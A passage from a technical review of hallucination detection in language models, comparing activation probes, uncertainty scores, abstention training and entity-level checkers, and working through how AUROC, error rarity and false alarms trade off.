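| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every detector did well on unassociated errors and much worse on association-driven ones, where answer probability and popularity were no better than guessing. Mistral's results were similar, with the last-token probe scoring 0.63 on association-driven errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

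At a threshold of 0.5, Llama's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and falsely flagged 7.5% of right answers. When the researchers trained and tested it on association-driven errors instead, it caught only 60% of them and falsely flagged 32% of right answers. Mixing both kinds of error in the training set lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and association-driven errors remained harder to detect.

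Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. The gap between the columns supports this, but their claim that association-driven errors leave "no internal cues" goes too far. For the best probe on Llama, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.72, well above 0.5, so the activations contain some information that separates these errors from right answers.

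Their silhouette scores can't rule out a truth signal either. These scores are close to 1 when two groups form separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. For Llama, the score was 0.40 for right answers versus unassociated errors but only 0.002 for right answers versus association-driven errors. Two groups can overlap this much and still differ along one useful direction. The direction that Lee and colleagues found accounted for less than 3% of the variation in activations, yet it gave an AUROC of 0.834 by itself.

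### How much the sorting explains

This study is partly circular, like those that use agreement both to sort errors and to detect them. Cheang and colleagues define association-driven errors by blocking attention to the name, so attention to the name is expected to matter more for those errors. They acknowledge this and offer other measurements as independent support. In separate tests, they corrupted the activations for the name and those at the last token. Both changes affected right answers and association-driven errors more than unassociated errors.

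Corrupting the name is only a partly independent test. Attention carries information from the name's activations, so an answer that depends on this attention will usually depend on those activations too. The popularity figures and the agreement between sampled answers provide stronger support because neither requires changing the network's internals.

The sorting may also partly explain why answer probability was useless for detecting association-driven errors, with an AUROC near 0.5. Blocking a name can change the output a lot only if the model's prediction was specific to that name. If the model had spread its probability over many common names, blocking would change little. The cutoff therefore tends to select high-certainty errors, whose probabilities resemble those of right answers.

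However, the selection makes the test more informative for the probes. It produces wrong answers that depend on recall about as much as right answers do, so a probe can no longer succeed just by detecting recall. If the activations contained a strong, separate truth signal, a probe should still have found it. The best score for these two models was 0.69, which suggests that any such signal was weak or hard for these probes to read. The test covered only family relations and birth dates, so the result may not hold for other kinds of fact.

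### Training a model to refuse

An alternative to adding a detector is to train the model itself to decline questions it would answer wrongly. Cheang and colleagues tried this with both kinds of error. They trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. They trained a second copy the same way, but with association-driven errors. They tested each copy on 200 new prompts of each kind.

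| Prompts that had led to | Refused after training on unassociated errors | Refused after training on association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 23.5% |
| Association-driven errors | 28% | 33% |
| Right answers | 29.5% | Shown only in a chart |

The first copy learned to refuse most prompts about people it knew little about. But it refused 59 out of 200 prompts that had led to right answers, compared with 56 that had led to association-driven errors, so its refusals didn't help distinguish right answers from these errors.

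Refusals could still make the model's remaining answers more accurate. If the test rates applied to all 12,293 prompts, the first copy would give about 4,800 answers, 51% of them right, compared with 29% before training. It would also lose about 1,000 right answers. Association-driven errors, which resemble right answers inside the network, would rise from 16% of errors before training to 43% of those that remain, because the training would remove mostly unassociated errors.

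The second copy refused only 33% of the association-driven errors, even though it had been trained on errors of that kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations for these errors varying so much from person to person that the model has no common pattern to learn. They plot the share of right answers that this copy refused but don't state the number, so the 33% is hard to interpret. If the copy also refused a third of the right answers, it had learned to refuse more often but not to distinguish these errors from right answers.

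### Probes on confident errors

Simhi and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their probes still worked on confident errors, and also when the type of introduction used to provoke errors changed. The researchers trained a probe to separate right answers from errors made with one kind of introduction, then tested it on errors made with another. Its results were within five percentage points of those for a probe trained and tested on the same kind. This suggests that the errors had something in common inside the network, even though the introductions often made the model miss different questions.

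A probe trained on a general set of errors worked less well than one trained on the model's own errors. Models differ in what they know and in which known facts they fail to produce, so a dataset built around one model may have the wrong labels for another model's probe.

These results show that probes can find some errors that look certain from the outside, but they don't show that probes detect truth. All the errors in these tests concern facts that the model gave correctly six times out of six before the prompt changed. The new prompt may have disrupted recall and left traces in the activations. A probe could then detect the disruption without encoding anything about truth, which would fit Cheang and colleagues' account.

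### Signals that appear after the answer

A probe may also find more if it reads the activations after the model has finished its answer. At the end of the prompt, the network is still computing what to write, but after the answer it can process the question and answer together. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition in people, who may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

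Researchers tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer. It answered 75.5% correctly. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct and asked for a second answer. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The second answers raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The probe predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from the confidence rating, token probabilities and similar outside measures scored 0.715. The activations therefore contain information about the model's later verdict that its stated confidence leaves out.

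The probe in this experiment predicts the model's own verdict, not whether the answer is true. The model confirmed about two-thirds of its errors, so even a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would miss those errors. *Not One Belief* describes a study by Kumaran with a similar result. Several models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

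Kumaran and colleagues found a weaker signal for whether the model could fix its mistakes. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outside measures did no better than guessing. This is some evidence that activations reflect whether the model holds the right answer, but 0.614 is too low to sort individual errors reliably.

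*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests predictions of correctness more directly. Probes outperformed open models' stated confidence in all three domains, which included factual questions and maths. Across most of the network's layers, probes that read activations after the answer were also better calibrated than probes that read them before it. The comparison with stated confidence somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the models stated their confidence without such training.

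### Detecting an error without predicting the outcome

A probe can detect one kind of problem almost perfectly and still give no useful information about whether the final answer is wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) showed this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the result of one step with a false value, such as a number ten times too large, and let the model continue. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

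A probe separated problems with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. It also worked on types of error it hadn't seen in training. The confidence ratings the models gave when asked were much less useful. Almost all of the ratings were one of two values, and answers with either value were wrong about equally often.

The researchers then looked only at problems with a planted error. In some, the error led to a wrong final answer, while in others the model recovered. The same probe could detect from the activations that the text contained an error, but it was close to chance at telling whether the model would recover.

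This experiment concerns false numbers in the prompt, not facts that a model recalls incorrectly from its weights, so the scores don't apply to factual questions. But it shows why the training labels matter. A probe trained to detect planted errors, one trained to predict a model's verdict and one trained to separate right from wrong answers may each perform well at their own task and still give different results for the same false statement.

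### Different errors in each study

Cheang and colleagues found that probes work poorly on association-driven errors, while Simhi and colleagues found that they remain effective on confident errors. Both results may be right despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies sort errors by different properties.

Cheang and colleagues test whether a wrong answer depends on the subject's name. They use one wording and one answer per question, so they don't test whether the model could answer correctly under other conditions. Simhi and colleagues test this, but not whether the wrong answer depends on the name. Kim and colleagues use a different rule, based on whether any rewording corrects the error.

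If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, Cheang and colleagues would call the error association-driven whether or not the model can produce the correct answer, "Honolulu". Simhi and colleagues test how probes handle errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, so they would include this error only if the model can produce "Honolulu".

A probe might detect the error more easily if the model can produce the right answer. If the network contains both "Honolulu" and "Chicago", the competition between them could leave a trace in the activations, whereas a network that contains only "Chicago" has nothing that conflicts with the answer. A mixture of both cases among the association-driven errors could explain why probes did only slightly better than chance on them.

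The studies also differ in their prompts and in where they examined activations. Simhi and colleagues provoked errors by changing the prompt, and in the transfer tests they read activations at the last token of the answer. Cheang and colleagues used plain prompts and traced recall only up to the point where the model begins to answer. Either difference could make errors easier to detect in Simhi and colleagues' tests, regardless of what the model knows.

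No study appears to have sorted the same errors both ways. Both research teams used Mistral-7B-v0.3, so an experiment could start with that model's association-driven errors. Researchers could test whether the model knows the right answer in each case, using the usual prompts and several paraphrases, then train the same probe on errors with and without signs of knowledge, reading the activations both before and after the answer. If the probe did well only on errors made despite knowledge, the trace of a competing right answer would be a plausible explanation. If it did well on both kinds of error after the answer but on neither before it, the position of the probe would matter more than what the model knows.

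## Why catching more confident errors means flagging more correct answers

Users of a detector must choose the score at which to flag an answer, and this choice is much harder with a weak detector. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on association-driven ones. To catch the same share of errors, a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 has to flag about five times as many correct answers as one with an AUROC of 0.93.

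### One threshold for 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and someone wants to catch 80 of the errors. Assume the suspicion scores of the right answers form a bell curve, and those of the wrong answers form another of the same width, centred higher. Where the curves overlap, lowering the threshold for flagging an answer catches more errors but also flags more right answers.

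If d is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a distance of 2.09, and an AUROC of 0.69 to a distance of 0.70. To catch 80% of the errors, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the wrong answers. The share of right answers that it flags is then

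false-alarm rate = Φ(0.84 − d).

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 flags 10.6% of the 900 correct answers, or about 96. One with an AUROC of 0.69 flags 55.6%, or about 500, because its threshold is below the score of the average correct answer. Only 80 of the weaker detector's 580 flagged answers (14%) are errors, hardly better than the 10% expected from flagging answers at random. The stronger detector flags 176 answers, of which 80 (45%) are errors.

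| Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms at AUROC 0.93, out of 900 | False alarms at AUROC 0.69, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 217 |
| 80 | 96 | 500 |
| 90 | 189 | 647 |
| 95 | 296 | 745 |

False alarms rise fastest when catching the last few errors. With the stronger detector, going from 50 errors caught to 80 adds between two and three false alarms per extra error. Going from 90 to 95 adds about 21 per extra error, because the remaining errors have scores typical of correct answers.

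Real scores don't have to follow bell curves. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on association-driven errors, it caught 60% of them and flagged 32% of correct answers, almost exactly the rate the curves predict. Their probe for unassociated errors caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of correct answers, where the curves predict 17%. The calculation therefore seems to be about right for association-driven errors, which are harder to catch, and to overestimate false alarms for unassociated ones.

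### Why rare errors make flags less reliable

The share of flags that are right, known as precision, also depends on how common errors are. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, H is the share of errors caught, and F is the false-alarm rate. When p is small, correct answers outnumber errors by so much that even a low false-alarm rate can flag more correct answers than errors.

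Error rates vary widely between sets of questions. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models were wrong on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, 74% of those from Natural Questions and 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. The table applies the two detectors from the worked example to these error rates, with both still catching 80% of the errors.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Precision at AUROC 0.93 | Precision at AUROC 0.69 |
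|---|---|---|
| 93% | 99% | 95% |
| 74% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | 45% | 14% |
| 2.5% | 16% | 4% |

Each detector is equally good at separating right from wrong in every row. The 95% in the top row is unimpressive, since flagging every answer would give 93%. In the bottom row, someone has to check about six of the stronger detector's flags to find one error, or 28 of the weaker detector's. If developers make errors rarer without improving detection, a growing share of the flags will be false alarms.

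In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), one detector is meant to find the tokens at which a false statement begins, which make up 2.4% of all tokens. Its AUROC was 0.895, but because those tokens are so rare, its precision averaged only 36% over the range of possible thresholds. That is still 15 times better than chance. Ignoring such rarity when judging a test is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

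### Confident errors among confident right answers

Errors are rarest among the answers a model gives with high certainty. Flagging every answer to which a well-calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.95 would catch 19 correct answers for every error. Better calibration can't lower this ratio, because a calibrated confidence of 0.95 means that 1 in 20 answers is wrong.

Suppose that, of the 1,000 answers in the worked example, the model is certain of 720 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and uncertain of 180 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The numbers are invented, but 30% of the errors are confident, which is within the range that Simhi and colleagues found for errors despite knowledge. The table shows what happens if a detector catches 80% of the errors in each group.

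| | Certain answers | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are wrong | 4% | 28% |
| Errors caught | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 |
| False alarms at AUROC 0.93 | 77 | 19 |
| Precision at AUROC 0.93 | 24% | 74% |
| False alarms at AUROC 0.69 | 400 | 100 |
| Precision at AUROC 0.69 | 6% | 36% |

Even a detector that worked equally well in both groups would be right three times as often when it flagged an uncertain answer as when it flagged a certain one. It would probably work less well on the certain answers. Cheang and colleagues' probes worked less well on association-driven errors, whose probabilities resembled those of right answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 among the certain answers and 0.93 among the uncertain ones has a precision of 6% and 74%, respectively.

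A detector that flags answers with low certainty ranks confident errors as the least suspicious, so it has to flag nearly every correct answer before it reaches them. A useful detector for confident errors therefore needs information other than certainty, such as activations or outside evidence. Even then, it has to find a small number of errors in a group that includes most of the model's correct answers.

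### The cost of cutting errors from 25% to 5%

Yona and colleagues use a simulation to show how much a model would lose if it abstained whenever its confidence was low. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1. They drew the scores of right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which favours high values, and those of wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3), which favours low ones. The two distributions overlap heavily, as they do in the language models the simulation imitates.

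They then adjusted the scores to match the share of right answers at each level. This made the calibration nearly perfect, with an average error of about 0.014, so any remaining problem had to come from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71.

Yona and colleagues count errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% therefore means removing 80% of the errors, as in the worked example. To do that, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers. Out of every 1,000 questions, it would go from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones to about 360 right and 50 wrong, and would decline the other 590. About 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong, because the 5% is a share of all 1,000 questions.

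The result can be checked without a simulation. Before the calibration step, a cutoff c leaves a fraction (1 − c)^1.3 of the wrong answers and removes a fraction c^1.8 of the right ones. A cutoff of 0.71 therefore leaves 20% of the wrong answers and removes 54% of the right ones, close to the reported 52%.

Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% of right answers for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more. The bell curves give similar losses of 52% at 0.71, 27% at 0.85 and 7% at 0.95. Because these are shares of the right answers, they don't depend on the starting error rate. At the same AUROC, removing 80% of a model's errors loses the same share of its right answers whether it was wrong 10% or 25% of the time.

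### Whether the limit is fixed

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. In their view, most progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge to models, and much less from improving their ability to detect gaps in that knowledge. The conjecture covers models without search or other tools and mainly concerns rare facts. If it is right, abstaining will always withhold some correct answers, which is one reason Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge.

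Evidence for the conjecture has to come from measured AUROCs, because the losses of 52%, 28% and 5% only show what follows from a given AUROC. Yona and colleagues find that measured AUROCs mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. In other studies, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68–0.72 on biographies. These models are old by current standards, and past scores don't rule out better results from later methods. Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, but those proofs don't set a maximum AUROC for questions about birthplaces.

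Further evidence comes from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about often obscure facts. Most leading models in Yona and colleagues' comparison rarely declined to answer and gave many wrong answers. Models that often declined gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. These results aren't necessarily the best the models could have done, because a model trained to answer whenever possible may give a wrong answer even if its activations contain a usable warning.

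Thinking can apparently make a model better at expressing its confidence but less willing to abstain when unsure. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which thinking made models hallucinate more and abstain less, and others in which it made them better at expressing their confidence. Thinking also removes some errors without any detector, since it helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recall many facts they had stored. That makes the trade-off less important in practice, but doesn't show that the remaining errors are any easier to tell from correct answers.

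#### Better probes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge. The team trained probes together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the network's layers. On TriviaQA, their detector for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 95% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The following year, Yona and colleagues described an AUROC of even 0.95 as far above any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch 80 of the 100 errors in the worked example with about 18 false alarms.

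But TriviaQA mostly asks about well-known facts, and the probe's training data included other questions from the same set. The results were much worse on SimpleQA, which has harder questions. Llama attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues then stopped the model whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, and found that reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. Wrong answers greatly outnumbered right ones on this test, so the rarity of errors can't explain the loss. The scores of right and wrong answers must have overlapped, as the conjecture predicts for obscure facts.

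Some researchers expect still better probes to solve the problem, because models may encode more about truth than current methods can extract. Yona and colleagues reply that this requires a common representation of truth that works for all rare facts, and they doubt that one exists. The results on TriviaQA and SimpleQA are compatible with either view. The overlap differs a lot between kinds of question, but these results don't show how far a better probe could reduce it on hard questions.

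#### Outside evidence

Evidence from outside the model can avoid the limit altogether, since it doesn't depend on what the weights contain. Tong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.987 by comparing answers with reliable profiles of the scientists involved. But few users have such profiles, and searching for evidence introduces its own errors.

Obeso and colleagues measured how often this happens. They inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, check the names, dates and other details by searching the web. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, it would catch 81 of the 100 errors in the worked example and produce 142 false alarms, more than a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because Obeso and colleagues treated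 a detail as false when the search found too little evidence either way. Newer models may search better.

#### Newer models that abstain more

Recent models have cut their errors by more than one would expect if AUROC had a fixed limit somewhere between 0.70 and 0.85. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, on which the "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that this rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy stayed at about 53%. If Google had reached the 50% rate only by making the older model decline its least certain answers, the model would have lost about 12% of its right answers, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. This estimate assumes that the model's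 confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.71. But these are two different models, so new knowledge may have made up for right answers lost to abstention.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model, provides a stronger test. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of questions, it had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and declined the rest or answered them only in part.

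Any estimate of how well Carbon separated its right answers from its errors depends on how many questions it would get right if it had to answer them all. If it would get 68% right, the highest accuracy of any model on the test, and partial answers count as declined, then Carbon avoided 86% of its errors and lost 14% of its right answers. Assuming its confidence in right answers and in errors follows two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94. The AUROC is 0.88 if Carbon would get 75% right, and falls below 0.85 only if it would get more than about 78% right.

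The estimate depends on an assumed accuracy and on the shape of the curves, but it casts doubt on a fixed ceiling at 0.85. The weaker claim, that perfect separation is impossible, could still be true. Even under the more favourable assumption, Carbon would have declined about one in seven of the questions it could have answered correctly.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

Neither catching 80% of errors nor reaching a 5% error rate is the right target for every purpose. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. If M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and q a calibrated probability that an answer is wrong, flagging the answer is worthwhile when

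q > F / (F + M).

If missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct answer, it makes sense to flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is nine times as bad, it makes sense to flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The table gives the best results the two detectors could achieve in the worked example, where 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

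| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | AUROC 0.93 | AUROC 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 errors caught, 16 false alarms | Almost nothing flagged |
| 9 times | 85 errors caught, 134 false alarms | 64 errors caught, 327 false alarms |
| 50 times | 97 errors caught, 371 false alarms | Nearly all errors caught, 884 false alarms |

If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, it is best not to use the weaker detector at all. If a miss is 50 times as bad, checking every answer works about as well as using the detector. The weaker detector makes a real difference only between these extremes. Catching exactly 80 errors is the best choice with the stronger detector if a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm, and with the weaker one if a miss is about 13 times as bad.

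How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag starts a quick web search, 500 false alarms may be acceptable. If it makes the model decline to answer, a user loses a correct answer with each false alarm. If it sends the answer to a human reviewer, false alarms take up the reviewer's time, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* warns that they can also reduce trust and lead people to ignore true alarms. A threshold set low to avoid misses can therefore cause new misses when tired reviewers stop looking closely. Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, notes that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

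People who choose between models also make this trade-off, even if they never set a threshold themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that in AA-Omniscience results from the model's launch, Argon answered 51% of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly with a rate of 51%. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore gave about 7 wrong answers and Astra about 19. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models tie at about 44 points each. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, Argon leads by 36 to 25.

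## Which correct statements get flagged in longer text

A model asked for a biography may write a hundred details, most of them right. One score for the whole text doesn't show which details to distrust, so a detector has to score each part separately. It then flags some correct words by mistake, and does so far more often for some kinds of word than for others.

### Splitting a text into details

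Fact-checking systems often break a sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" becomes one statement about the date and another about the town, so a checker can mark the date right and the town wrong. But the rewritten statements no longer match the original text word for word. A detector that uses token probabilities or activations needs spans from the original text, and researchers call these spans entities.

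*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set that marks individual entities in longer text as correct or wrong. It uses 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in which the FActScore project had already marked each atomic fact true or false. GPT-4o transferred those marks to the matching words, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. The set has 18,785 entities, about 120 per biography, and 15% of them are wrong. The entities include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct.

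The simplest score for an entity is the average surprise of its n tokens:

score = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Here xᵢ is a token and p is the probability a model gives it. Yeh and colleagues took these probabilities from 17 open models, such as Llama 3 8B, that hadn't written the biographies. The score therefore measures how unlikely the text is under the model scoring it. A correct detail may look suspicious if GPT-3.5 learned it in training but Llama didn't.

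### Why a correct word can look doubtful

A token's probability depends on the wording as well as the fact. Suppose a model has learned that Edda Marlow, the invented composer, was born in Selkirk, and has generated "Edda Marlow was born in". It gives "the" a probability of 0.40 (for "the Scottish Borders"), "a" 0.38 (for "a small mill town"), "Selkirk" 0.20 and "Edinburgh" 0.02. The true continuations total 0.98, but "Selkirk" still has a negative log probability of −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 as Obama's birthplace, that false word scores only 0.11. A detector that flags tokens with high scores would therefore flag "Selkirk" before "Chicago".

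Correct statements that contain rare words, such as specific names, are especially likely to be flagged. The model divides probability between the name and common words that fit almost anywhere. The name also appears less often in the training data, so the model may give it a low probability even in a correct sentence.

Researchers have tried to correct for both effects. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) takes the ten most likely alternatives to a token and counts only those that a second model judges to mean the same as the token or contradict it. In the example, "the" and "a" drop out, and the score of "Selkirk" falls to −ln(0.20/0.22), or 0.10. Focus instead gives rare words more weight. If place names have a weight of 8 and "the" and "a" a weight of 0.5, the adjusted probability of "Selkirk" is 0.74 and its score is 0.30.

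Correcting for wording can remove a false alarm, but it doesn't help detect a confident error. Neither correction makes the false birthplace more likely to be flagged. If Honolulu is the only alternative to Chicago, "Chicago" still scores 0.11 under both.

### What five methods flagged

Yeh and colleagues compared the simple score, which they call likelihood, with four others: entropy, SAR, CCP (described above), and Focus. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. SAR multiplies a token's surprise by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. Focus weights words by rarity, scores only keywords such as names, and adds part of earlier words' scores to those of later words.

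An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with each threshold set for the best balance of precision and recall (the share of errors caught). The last column applies those figures to an average biography with 18 wrong entities and 102 correct ones.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct entities flagged, out of 102 |
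|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.18 | 0.74 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.86 | 76 |
| CCP | 0.15 | 1.00 | 102 |
| SAR | 0.26 | 0.51 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.38 | 0.66 | 19 |

At its best threshold, CCP effectively flags everything, since its precision equals the share of entities that are wrong. CCP's correction works in the Selkirk example, but it may work less well when the second model has to compare single tokens, which are often fragments of words. Using a larger model to read the text barely helped any method except Focus, which improved markedly with the larger of two Gemma models.

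The correct entities that Focus flagged were mostly names. In a biography of the actress and singer Taral Hicks, it marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both accurate. Suspicion of names isn't baseless, because roughly a third of the words in names, dates and similar items were wrong in these biographies. But a rule that flagged all of them would then have a precision of about a third, not far below the 0.38 that Focus achieved. (The comparison is rough, since one figure counts words and the other entities.)

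Scoring words by likelihood also flagged correct words at the start of sentences, such as "Fernandinho began", because many openings are possible there and each has a low probability. By the end of a sentence the model has fewer options and looks more certain, but 36% of the last six words were wrong, compared with 9% of the first six. Focus caught more of these late errors by treating words as more suspect when they followed other suspect words, but it also flagged more correct words late in the sentence.

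Scoring an entity by its average surprise discards other useful information too. A birthplace may look unlikely by itself but fit the nationality and school named in the next sentence. *Enoki* (2026) reports results on the same test set for a detector that extracts facts from the text and verifies each one. Its AUROC was 0.80, only slightly above the 0.78 of GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt, but its precision, averaged over all thresholds, was 55%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. AUROC can hide such a difference because it rises when a detector correctly leaves easy words unflagged, and easy words such as prepositions make up much of the text.

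### Probes that flag names during writing

A probe depends less on wording, because researchers train it on whether a detail is right. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and trained probes on labels that Claude 4 Sonnet assigned after searching the web. The probes score every token as the model writes it, and an entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. An average would weaken the warning when only some tokens are wrong, as the last digits may be in "born in 2002".

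On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a plain probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and a probe with LoRA adapters reached 0.90, while a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe detected 72% of the wrong entities. At those rates, it would detect 13 errors in the average biography and raise 10 false alarms, whereas likelihood detects 13 errors but raises 61 false alarms. The two studies used different texts and defined entities differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

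Some of the probes' apparent false alarms may come from errors in the labels. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. Short questions are easier to label, but probes trained on them scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

The probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. They did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state correct facts that the smaller one doesn't know. Obscure but accurate details are therefore probably at particular risk of being flagged when a weaker model checks a stronger one.

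Looking for invented entities can also miss false claims about real ones. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", the person and the city are real, and only the relation between them is false. Claude sometimes labelled a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues don't rely on their method to catch these errors.

### When the source is silent

A detector can also check whether a document supports a text, which is different from checking whether the text is true. Ren (2026) encountered this difference in *MAM-AI* when testing a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device and answers from clinical guidelines. Ren gave three models the relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions, under three prompts each, and checked the answers with Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations.

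Lynx had a precision of only 0.36–0.57 because it flagged answers that left something out or declined to respond. An incomplete answer may be unhelpful, but it doesn't add a false statement, so Ren had GPT-5 sort the flags. For Gemma 4, the small model used in the assistant, with its original prompt, 79 flags were contradictions or unsupported additions and 90 were omissions or refusals. The published counts for the other eight combinations of model and prompt imply a precision above 0.57, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The cause seems clearer, because the open model gpt-oss-120b made the same mistake and failed Ren's validation tests. A detector that treats refusals as errors penalises a model for abstaining, even when abstaining prevents a false statement.

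Correct details missing from the source caused a different kind of false alarm. Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination, and used the results to estimate how many errors Lynx had missed. Under one prompt, this raised the estimated error rate of Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model tested, from 1% to 96%. Ren attributes the jump to the length of the model's answers, which contained sound clinical details that weren't in the three passages supplied. GPT-5 counted those details as unsupported. Longer, better-informed answers contain more correct statements that a narrow source doesn't support.

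Judges can also misread correct, relevant advice. In another test, gpt-oss-120b rated Gemma's instructions for a choking child (back blows followed by chest thrusts) as dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 assessed them as standard first aid, but Ren, who isn't a clinician, couldn't confirm this.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 reviews

Scientific peer reviews are a harder test because they mix factual claims about a paper with opinions about its quality. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as an error if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers and found 20 errors. The researchers then tested several models, including a version of Qwen3-32B that they had fine-tuned on reviews with inserted errors.

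| Detector | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct reviews flagged, out of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
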